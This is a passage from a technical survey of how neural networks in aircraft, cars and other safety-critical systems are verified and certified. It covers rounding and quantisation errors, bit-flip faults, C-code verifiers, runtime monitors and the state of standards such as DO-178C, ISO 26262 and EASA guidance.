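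| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

Each tool's count of correct counterexamples was the same under both rules, so the 433 additional wrong answers must all have been proof claims contradicted by a borderline counterexample. SobolBox, which samples outputs without proving anything, gave 382 of them. For the other tools, many of the "wrong" proofs may be correct in exact arithmetic. NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking between the two rules.

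If a property holds or fails depending on the sixth decimal place, the network has no safety margin there. The engineer should either change the network or state a property that it satisfies by a wider margin, and does not need to decide which rule is fairer.

Manino and colleagues roughly measured how often the gap matters by translating networks from the 2022 competition into C and rerunning the known counterexamples. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of the 208 false properties, but none of the 11 known counterexamples for the other two did.

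### Verifying the C code itself

A more direct approach is to verify the program itself instead of the ideal network. General-purpose software verifiers can do this in principle, because they model each floating-point operation bit by bit, including its rounding. Many of them turn the program and the property being checked into one large logical formula and search for an input that leads to an error.

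Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs, each with a property to check. About half of the properties hold. They established most of the correct answers beforehand, for example by running a function on every possible 32-bit number. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, an incorrect verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

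| Type of task | Tasks | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Functions from the C maths library | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Small networks made for the benchmark | 380 | 8% | 2% |
| Networks from the 2022 verification competition | 331 | 3% | 0% |

CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 incorrect ones. ESBMC came second with 162 correct and none incorrect. Nearly all the errors were false alarms, which waste engineers' time but do not hide faults. The exceptions came from PeSCo, which classified ten faulty networks as safe.

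Most of the tools failed on whole networks. CBMC was the only one to settle any of the 331 tasks from the 2022 competition, whose networks have between 64 and 512 neurons, and it settled 80. The benchmark also contains networks built from logical formulas, much like the 3SAT networks described earlier. ESBMC settled all 12 of those with five variables, four with eight variables and none of the larger ones. Network verifiers can settle such problems with up to 100 variables. Their task is easier because they can treat a neuron as a straight line on either side of zero, whereas a software verifier has to reason about the rounding of every addition.

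The other obstacle was the maths library, which supplies functions such as the exponential and the hyperbolic tangent. The C standard does not fix their results to the last digit, and many verifiers have no model of them. Manino and colleagues added the source code of two such libraries to the 180 tasks that needed them. With one of the libraries, nearly all the incorrect verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka disappeared, but two other tools went from giving almost no verdicts to giving mostly incorrect ones. ESBMC did slightly worse, probably because it had more code to analyse.

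The tools have improved unevenly since researchers began measuring them on networks. In 2023, ESBMC gave 295 incorrect verdicts on these tasks because of a bug in one of its algorithms. An earlier version of the benchmark exposed the bug, and ESBMC's 2024 edition gave no incorrect verdicts. The 2025 edition raised the number of correct verdicts from 162 to 231 but also gave ten incorrect ones. The 2026 edition gave no incorrect verdicts but only 114 correct ones. All the authors help to develop ESBMC, although they ran it unmodified. They plan to adapt two techniques from network verifiers, branch and bound and linear relaxation, to floating-point arithmetic.

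### Quantisation

Small devices often store weights in far fewer than 32 bits. Tesla's self-driving chip, for example, stores them all as 8-bit integers, according to Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*. This is called quantisation. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight w with a whole number q:

q = round(w / s)

Here s is the step size, and the program uses s·q in place of w. If q falls outside the range the bits can hold, the program replaces it with the nearest value in that range.

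For example, the retrained alarm network from the section on testing computes y = 0.7·h1 + h2. Four bits can hold the whole numbers from −8 to 7. A common rule sets s so that the largest weight in the layer, here 1, becomes exactly 7, which gives s = 1/7. The weight 0.7 becomes round(4.9) = 5, so the program uses 5/7, or about 0.714, in place of 0.7.

Before quantisation, the alarm stays silent whenever x2 is at least x1 and x1 + x2 is at most 1.42, because h2 is then 0 and y is at most 0.7 × 1.42 = 0.994. After quantisation, the weight of 0.7 becomes 0.714, so the input (0.5, 0.92) gives y = 0.714 × 1.42 = 1.014, and the alarm sounds. The property proved for the original network is therefore false for the network on the device. With 8 bits, the weight becomes 89/127, or about 0.7008, and a new calculation is needed to show that the property holds again.

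If a device rounds only the weights, verification changes little, because an ordinary verifier can check the network with the rounded weights. Many devices also round the output of every neuron so they need only integer arithmetic. ReLU then changes from two straight lines into a staircase, with up to 256 levels for 8-bit outputs. Splitting a neuron into "on" and "off" no longer makes it linear, so the standard branch-and-bound method does not work as before.

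### Carrying a proof over to the quantised network

An engineer can keep the original proof by showing that quantisation changes the output only slightly. In the 4-bit example, quantisation raises y by (5/7 − 0.7)·h1, which is at most 0.029 because h1 is at most 2. Wherever we can prove that the original output is at most 0.97, the quantised alarm also stays silent.

For larger networks, a tool has to compute the error bound. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, enclose the outputs of both networks in zonotopes and subtract one from the other. They enclose the staircase between two parallel lines, much as zonotope methods do with ReLU, then add further conditions to cut off impossible values. They tested this on ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits, and compared it with the symbolic mode of an earlier tool, QEBVerif. The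 table gives the average width of the error bounds:

| Largest change to each input | Zonotopes with extra conditions | QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.074 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 0.102 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The regions in the last row are about nine times as wide as those in the first, but the zonotope bounds are 500 times as wide. Nearly all of the bounds' width must come from the approximations in the method rather than from quantisation. For changes of 0.074, going from 6 to 10 bits made the quantisation steps 16 times finer but changed the zonotope bounds by less than 0.3%.

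An engineer could divide a large region into small boxes and bound the error in each. Covering one region from the last row takes 9⁵ (about 59,000) boxes of the size used in the first row. At the reported tenth of a second per box, this would take about an hour and a half. The method would be impractical for an image with thousands of pixels.

The alternative is to prove the property directly for the integer program. Each rounding step is encoded exactly, as the condition that q is a whole number and differs from the unrounded value by at most 0.5. A mixed-integer or logic solver then searches for a counterexample. This needs neither a margin nor an original proof, but Debbas and colleagues describe such methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale. For a tiny network, an engineer can try every input. Two 8-bit inputs have 65,536 combinations, but the five inputs of ACAS Xu would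 have about 1.1 trillion at the same precision, which would take three and a half years to test at 10,000 per second.

### Is a quantised network harder to verify?

A 2021 proof that a version of the verification problem is PSPACE-hard seemed to show that quantisation makes verification fundamentally harder. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems are harder than those in NP.

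In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) argue that many readers misunderstood this result. The 2021 paper allowed properties about individual bits, which can describe much more complicated sets of inputs than ordinary inequalities can. Alsmann et al. prove that if the number format is fixed and the property consists of linear inequalities, as for ACAS Xu, the problem is NP-complete, just as it is for real numbers. The problem is in NP because a counterexample is a short list of bits that anyone can check by running the network.

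Alsmann and colleagues attribute the higher complexity to the specification language, but their own results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Even with properties about individual bits, the problem stays NP-complete if the network's weights are already in the device's format. The PSPACE-hardness applies when the number format is a separate part of the problem. An engineer can then specify a million-bit format by writing a seven-digit number, so the computation can be far larger than its description. For a network already stored in 8 bits, quantisation does not change the worst-case complexity class, although today's solvers may still be much slower.

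### Flipped bits in memory

A correct program can still give wrong answers if its weights change in memory. Radiation can flip a stored bit, and an attacker can flip bits deliberately with Rowhammer, which accesses rows of a memory chip so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge.

Flipping one bit can greatly change a weight's value. In signed 8-bit storage, 85 is 01010101. Flipping the first bit, which counts as −128, gives 11010101, or −43. Floating-point weights are even more vulnerable. Flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.078125 into 1.25 × 2¹²⁴, a number with 38 digits.

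In the original two-neuron network, the weight −1 from x2 to h2 is stored in 8 bits as −127, or 10000001. Flipping the first bit gives 00000001, which changes the weight to 1/127, or about 0.008. For the input (0.8, −0.8), the output then falls from 1.6 to 0.79 and the alarm no longer sounds. A checksum at power-on, as in the helicopter project, would not detect a flip later in the flight.

Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier, which they describe as the first tool to prove that a property survives such flips. A simple approach would verify a separate network for every possible flip, but an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 8-bit parameters has more than 100,000 of them. BFAVerifier works through the parameters one at a time:

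1. It replaces the parameter with ranges that cover every value it could have after a flip.
2. It propagates bounds through the network for all these values and all permitted inputs together.
3. If the bounds are too loose, it halves the range and tries again.
4. It passes any parameters that remain unsettled to a mixed-integer solver, which can find an actual harmful flip.

In tests on digit-recognition networks, the bound calculation was up to 30 times faster than the simple approach.

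They also tested BFAVerifier on ACAS Xu, using retrained networks because DeepPoly could prove few of the properties for the original ones. They took 55 pairs of a network and a property that held for it, and checked each pair with up to one, two or four flipped bits in any single parameter. Of the resulting 165 tasks, BFAVerifier proved that the property still held in 14, found bit flips that broke it in 133 (81%), and timed out on 18.

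Few parameters were vulnerable. Depending on the property, the bound calculation alone proved 98.0% to 99.9% of the parameters safe on average, leaving about 13 to 260 in each network. A developer can protect just those, for instance by storing extra copies. Vulnerable parameters were more common in the early layers.

For the digit-recognition networks, the researchers suggest that larger networks are more resistant to bit flips, but their results for small networks do not fully support this. With 8-bit weights and one flipped bit, a network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons kept its answer for all 20 test images, whichever bit flipped. With five such layers, there was at least one bit flip for every image that changed the network's answer.

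These proofs cover damage to only one parameter at a time. An ACAS Xu network has about 84 million pairs of parameters, and Zhang and colleagues have no efficient way to check them all. The proofs also assume that the program itself and its intermediate results stay intact.

### Making the device predictable

Plain C code like the function shown earlier always adds in the same order unless the compiler rearranges the additions, and this fixed order removes one source of uncertainty. Szász and colleagues expect bound propagation to be sound for a device running this kind of code if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules, but they have not built such a verifier.

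The main drawback of fixing the order of additions is lower speed, because parallel units can no longer combine their partial sums in whatever order they finish, and the library can no longer choose the fastest method for each case. A fixed order can still be efficient, as long as the verifier follows it too. The proof also applies only to that combination of compiler, library and processor, so the engineer has to repeat the proof if a compiler update changes the order.

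A fixed-point number is an integer multiplied by an agreed step, such as 1/64, so adding fixed-point numbers gives the same result in any order unless the total overflows. A 32-bit total can hold the sum of more than 130,000 products of 8-bit numbers. In the two-neuron network, whose weights are all 1 or −1, the additions need no rounding. When both neurons are on, y is exactly 2·x1, and the alarm sounds at the first value of x1 above 0.5. With other weights, the program still has to round after multiplying, but the error has a known limit.

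The network loses some accuracy and takes more work to design. An engineer has to choose a range for every layer. If the range is too narrow, large values get cut off, and if it is too wide, the steps between values become coarse. The helicopter project had to replace its activation functions to keep the values within limits. The loss of accuracy can be small. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a digit-recognition network with three layers of 100 neurons was right 97.5% of the time with 8-bit weights and 97.0% with 4-bit weights.

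A deterministic processor executes the same program in the same way every time, which makes the fixed order reliable. Simple single-core processors are nearly deterministic, but they are slow, as the speech example showed, and a large image network needs far more arithmetic.

If a component needs a faster chip on which engineers can't fix the order of additions, they can still allow for the worst order. Rounding changes the result of each 32-bit addition by at most one part in 2²⁴. Unless something overflows, the total error for a sum of n products, added in any order, is therefore at most about n/2²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 10, that is 0.0006. A verifier would have to widen its bounds by this amount at every neuron and carry the extra width through all later layers, so it could no longer prove properties that hold only narrowly.

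## What safety standards accept as evidence

Regulators and safety assessors decide whether the proofs, test results and code checks for a learned component are enough. The standards they use assume complete requirements and readable code.

### Cars: what remains of ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics or software malfunction. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A, for the lowest risk, to ASIL D, for the highest. Its software part lists 83 methods, and the grade determines how strongly it recommends each one. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the underlying principle is that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The standard focuses on that rigour rather than on measuring an error rate.

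The methods can be grouped by what each requires from a component. The last column is approximate because some methods don't fit neatly into one group.

| Purpose of the methods | Number | Use with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and checking the architecture, detecting errors and recovering from them | 27 | Mostly unchanged, because the network is one box among others |
| Testing | 26 | Usable if someone knows the right output, but code coverage needs a replacement |
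| Coding rules, and designing and checking individual units | 30 | Mostly need readable code, so they suit the program that runs the network but not its weights |

Salay and Czarnecki calculated the effect more precisely. They gave a method a weight of 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if it only recommends it, then worked out how much of the total weight is still usable when something is missing:

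| What is missing | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | 50% | 52% |
| A readable implementation | 26% | 97% |

An ACAS Xu network belongs in the second row because its lookup table serves as a specification. A pedestrian detector has neither a specification nor a readable implementation. The researchers give no score for that combination, but the score can't exceed the lower figure in each column, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain.

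They propose new requirements to fill the gaps, including partial specifications and rules for data sets. They also note that a readable pedestrian detector would be worth reviewing even without a specification, because any reviewer knows what a pedestrian looks like and could spot bad logic.

A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from the limits of a correctly working system, since a car can also miss a pedestrian when nothing has malfunctioned. Salay and Czarnecki, writing while it was still in preparation, said it addressed scenarios and vehicle tests but not software development. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. It covers data, training, testing and monitoring in service. Developers are expected to argue that their evidence is sufficient, but they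 do not have to provide a formal proof.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which covers industry in general, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs additional methods, which developers can identify. Nobody knows of suitable methods for the third. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have since been working on a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

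### Aircraft: tracing, coverage and credit for proofs

The aviation software standard DO-178C relies on tracing and structural coverage to find unintended behaviour, but neither works for a neural network's weights. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a Collins Aerospace presentation, Cofer (2023) says that the tracing objectives are irrelevant to a neural network and that coverage does not reveal missing requirements or insufficient data. Developers therefore need another way to show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour.

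This matters less at level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. At that level, the standard requires developers to test software against its requirements, largely as a black box. Above it, developers must also verify low-level requirements and measure coverage. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites projects that showed that selected learned components, including a network that classifies runway signs, are compatible with conventional assurance up to level C.

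DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to replace some tests with proofs. The proof method must be sound, and developers must justify its assumptions. A proof doesn't execute any code, so instead of measuring coverage, developers must show that the requirements are complete, that no unintended data flows exist and that the program contains no unexplained code. They still have to run some tests on the target computer.

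These proofs have saved work on ordinary code. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes a 2004 pilot project in which engineers at Dassault Aviation used Frama-C to replace some robustness tests of flight-control software. It estimates that this could save hundreds of person-days on large avionics systems, which have thousands of test cases.

The completeness check is the difficult part for a neural network. The ten ACAS Xu properties cover only a few situations, so proving all of them would still leave most of the network's behaviour without a requirement. Proving that the network agrees with the whole lookup table would close that gap. Nobody can write a complete set of requirements for a camera-based component.

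### Learning assurance and the European rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its approach on "learning assurance". Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition, which covers all planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements and works on new inputs.

Ordinary development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for preparing the data, training the model and verifying it, which makes a W. Its guidance asks for several kinds of evidence:

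- **Static checks.** Developers define quality requirements for the data, such as completeness and correct labels, and check the data against them. They also document how each version of the model came from its data.
- **Tests.** They measure performance on independent data that reflects operating conditions, including unusual ones.
- **Generalisation.** They give a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, EASA acknowledges that the bounds from statistical learning theory are usually too loose for large networks.
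- **Proof.** EASA is exploring formal methods as one acceptable way to meet its objectives, but does not require them.
- **Explanation.** Engineers need to understand the model well enough to justify and debug it, and users need to understand its outputs. Rule extraction is one suggested technique. If developers can't fully explain the model, EASA expects additional safety measures.
- **Implementation.** Developers show that converting the trained model into on-board software does not degrade its behaviour.

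The guidance does not allow a learned component at integrity levels A or B for now, and accepts only offline supervised learning. EASA also grades AI by the role people keep. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, it lists four levels, from level 0, where AI processes information without any link to a decision, to level 3, where it operates with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the integrity levels. A level 1 system that only advises a pilot can still be dangerous if the advice is wrong.

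The guidance is not yet law. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, which set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft third edition of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 systems, and took comments on it until August 12.

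### A joint standard that is still a draft

American and European engineers are writing a standard that regulators in both places could accept, as they accept DO-178C. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with publication now targeted for December 31. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

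The first edition covers only supervised learning that ends before release, and only components up to level C. If the safety assessment assigns a higher level, developers cannot use it. Cofer outlines four stages in an earlier version of the standard:

1. Developers use the requirements to define the operational design domain and the data sets, then train the model.
2. They verify the trained model and look for unintended behaviour.
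3. They implement it with conventional methods.
4. They show that the implementation keeps the properties of the trained model on the target hardware.

For stage 2, Cofer distinguishes three qualities. Generalisation concerns inputs within the domain that lie between the training examples. Stability concerns small changes around those examples and is close to what verification researchers call local robustness. Cofer uses robustness to mean sensible behaviour near the edge of the domain, so an engineer who reports a proof of "robustness" has to state which meaning applies.

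The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no detailed rules for AI and decides case by case what evidence to accept. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example, a small Collins network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a slower algorithm and is assigned level D, the lowest level that carries assurance requirements. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved a document setting out how this evidence could show compliance. It did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger program.

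The FAA is concerned that the joint standard concentrates on the development process and too little on the finished component. It wants developers to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and to show that the deployed system meets them:

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain ("intended") and outside it ("unintended") |
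| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use |
| Confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output calculation is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs |

Bound propagation could provide evidence about sensitivity, and tests could estimate expected error. The FAA uses "unintended" more narrowly than Cofer does. Under the FAA's definition, a false alarm from the two-neuron network at (0.4, 0.9) would be an error in the network's intended behaviour, because the input is inside the permitted square.

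Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers build aircraft and avionics, warn that different rules on each side of the Atlantic could force developers to certify a component twice. Research on suitable evidence continues. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still reports uncertainty about how to certify machine learning components with confidence.

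### Railways and the EU AI Act

EN 50716 is the European standard for railway software. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) is a draft amendment that mainly adds clarifications and guidance on machine learning. National standards bodies have been reviewing it since April 2026, and publication is planned for April 2027.

The EU AI Act applies across industries. For high-risk systems, it requires risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. It calls for testing and for information that lets users interpret the output, but does not require formal proof. An amendment postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). For aircraft, cars and trains, the Act's requirements are introduced through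 each sector's own rules, as in EASA's rulemaking for aviation.

### Proofs about a bearing-life estimator

Collins and EASA tried out formal methods as certification evidence in a joint project called ForMuLA, whose report came out in April 2023. The project used a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground. Collins has also contributed networks of this kind to the verification competitions described by Kaulen and colleagues and by Ladner and colleagues.

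According to Cofer, the project's engineers used statistical methods to assess data quality and formal verification to check stability, robustness and monotonicity. EASA concluded that such methods can contribute evidence for several of its certification objectives, including stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour.

A proof of stability or monotonicity doesn't establish that the estimate is accurate. Accuracy has to be tested against bearings whose actual life is known. The proofs also don't cover the quality of the bearing records or the on-board program, which need other checks.

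EASA names scalability as the main challenge and calls for more research on models with many inputs. The example was also easy from a safety point of view, because an engineer on the ground has time to question a strange estimate. The project shows that a regulator will consider proofs as part of the evidence, but it did not test whether they would be enough for a function that acts in flight.

### Limiting the network with a monitor and a backup

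If the evidence for a network is too weak, developers can restrict what the network can do. A conventionally verified monitor checks each output, or the state of the vehicle, and switches control to a simpler backup when the network is about to cause danger. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) recommends both run-time monitoring and a predictable fallback for air mobility and space systems.

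Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration with this design. A neural network and a backup planner each propose a path. A separate program predicts where both aircraft will go, checks whether they will stay far enough apart, and selects a path. The team also tested the system with a deliberately defective network.

There was good reason not to rely on the network alone. Collins engineers had used the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They found that the network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

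A monitor shifts what must be proved from the network to a smaller program. Suppose a network controls a car's speed and the monitor must prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared takes 40 metres to stop. A half-second delay before the brakes act adds 10 metres, and checking only every tenth of a second adds 2. If the speed stays constant until the brakes act, the monitor must take over at least 52 metres from the obstacle.

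The developers still have to show several things about this arrangement:

- The distance reading must be accurate. If it is 5 metres too long, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. If the reading comes from the same camera network, the monitor shares that network's mistakes.
- The backup must be able to recover from every state in which it might take over. Brakes that are weaker on ice need a longer distance.
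- False alarms must be rare enough. Hard braking on a motorway because of a plastic bag can cause a crash.
- The network must not be able to block the monitor, for instance by using up the processor time they share.

A monitor also makes it easier to argue that a system's failure rate is very low. Suppose the network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the monitor misses one such failure in 100,000, and the backup always works. Accidents then happen once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure formula, showing the network's rate takes about 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and showing the monitor's rate takes about 300,000 dangerous situations, all of which it catches. Both tests are large, but far smaller than the 3 billion accident-free hours needed to show the combined rate directly.

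This works only if the monitor's figure applies to the situations in which the network fails. If half of the network's failures occur in fog, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those, the accident rate is about 500 times higher than the calculation suggests. The developers therefore need to test the monitor in the conditions where the network fails.

Adding a monitor does not automatically lower the requirements for the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not reduce the requirements for a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. The component must meet the full requirements of the level the safety assessment assigns to it.

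### When a table can correct every error

For collision avoidance, developers can find the network's errors in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* tests this on HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems that advise turns and climbs or descents, respectively. The researchers ran the networks on every grid point in the tables and stored the correct advisory for each point where a network was wrong. In operation, a check module searches the stored errors for the current state and runs the network only if it finds no match.

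| System | Network correct | Networks | Stored corrections | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point. The paper argues that this satisfies EASA's objectives for generalisation and for verification against requirements, because no unseen grid points remain. For inputs between grid points, the system uses the nearest grid point. The earlier version of the method checked whole boxes with verification tools, so it also covered the points in between.

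The paper compares these sizes with at least 4 GiB for a table-based ACAS X, which is a much larger system. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points and VCAS about 36.5 million, so a plain list storing each point's advisory in one byte would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB respectively. Such a list would give the same answers without a neural network and would be much easier to certify. The researchers expect better encoding to reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB, so a network may still save space there, and perhaps more in a full-scale system. They have not yet shown this, and they expect a production version to be considerably larger than theirs.

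### Should learned components reach the highest levels?

One argument for adapting the existing standards is that much of them still applies. The program that runs a network is ordinary software, the system's safety assessment hardly changes, and most testing methods work if a specification exists. Cofer argued in 2023 that regulators could start with low-criticality components, for which tests of the whole component may be enough, and with simple networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs. Cofer would allow these simple networks even at level A, but their developers would have to rule out unintended behaviour through formal proof, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Complex networks, such as those that process images, would not qualify yet.

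The main argument for a strict ceiling is that learned components have no safety record comparable to that of ordinary software, which is part of why regulators trust the objectives for ordinary software. At level A, a single failure can destroy an aircraft. The committee behind ED-324 defends its limit at level C as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Its members, who include the regulators, have not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

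The ceiling is easy to apply, but it excludes both a small network that developers have proved equal to a trusted table and a pedestrian detector that nobody can specify. Cofer's distinction fits the technical evidence better, although "simple" would need a careful definition, because most verification tools proved nothing even for the tiny drone controller described earlier. A regulator that wanted to make exceptions could ask for a complete specification and a finished proof, whatever the size of the network. Few of today's learned components would pass, and most of those would replace tables and algorithms that already work.
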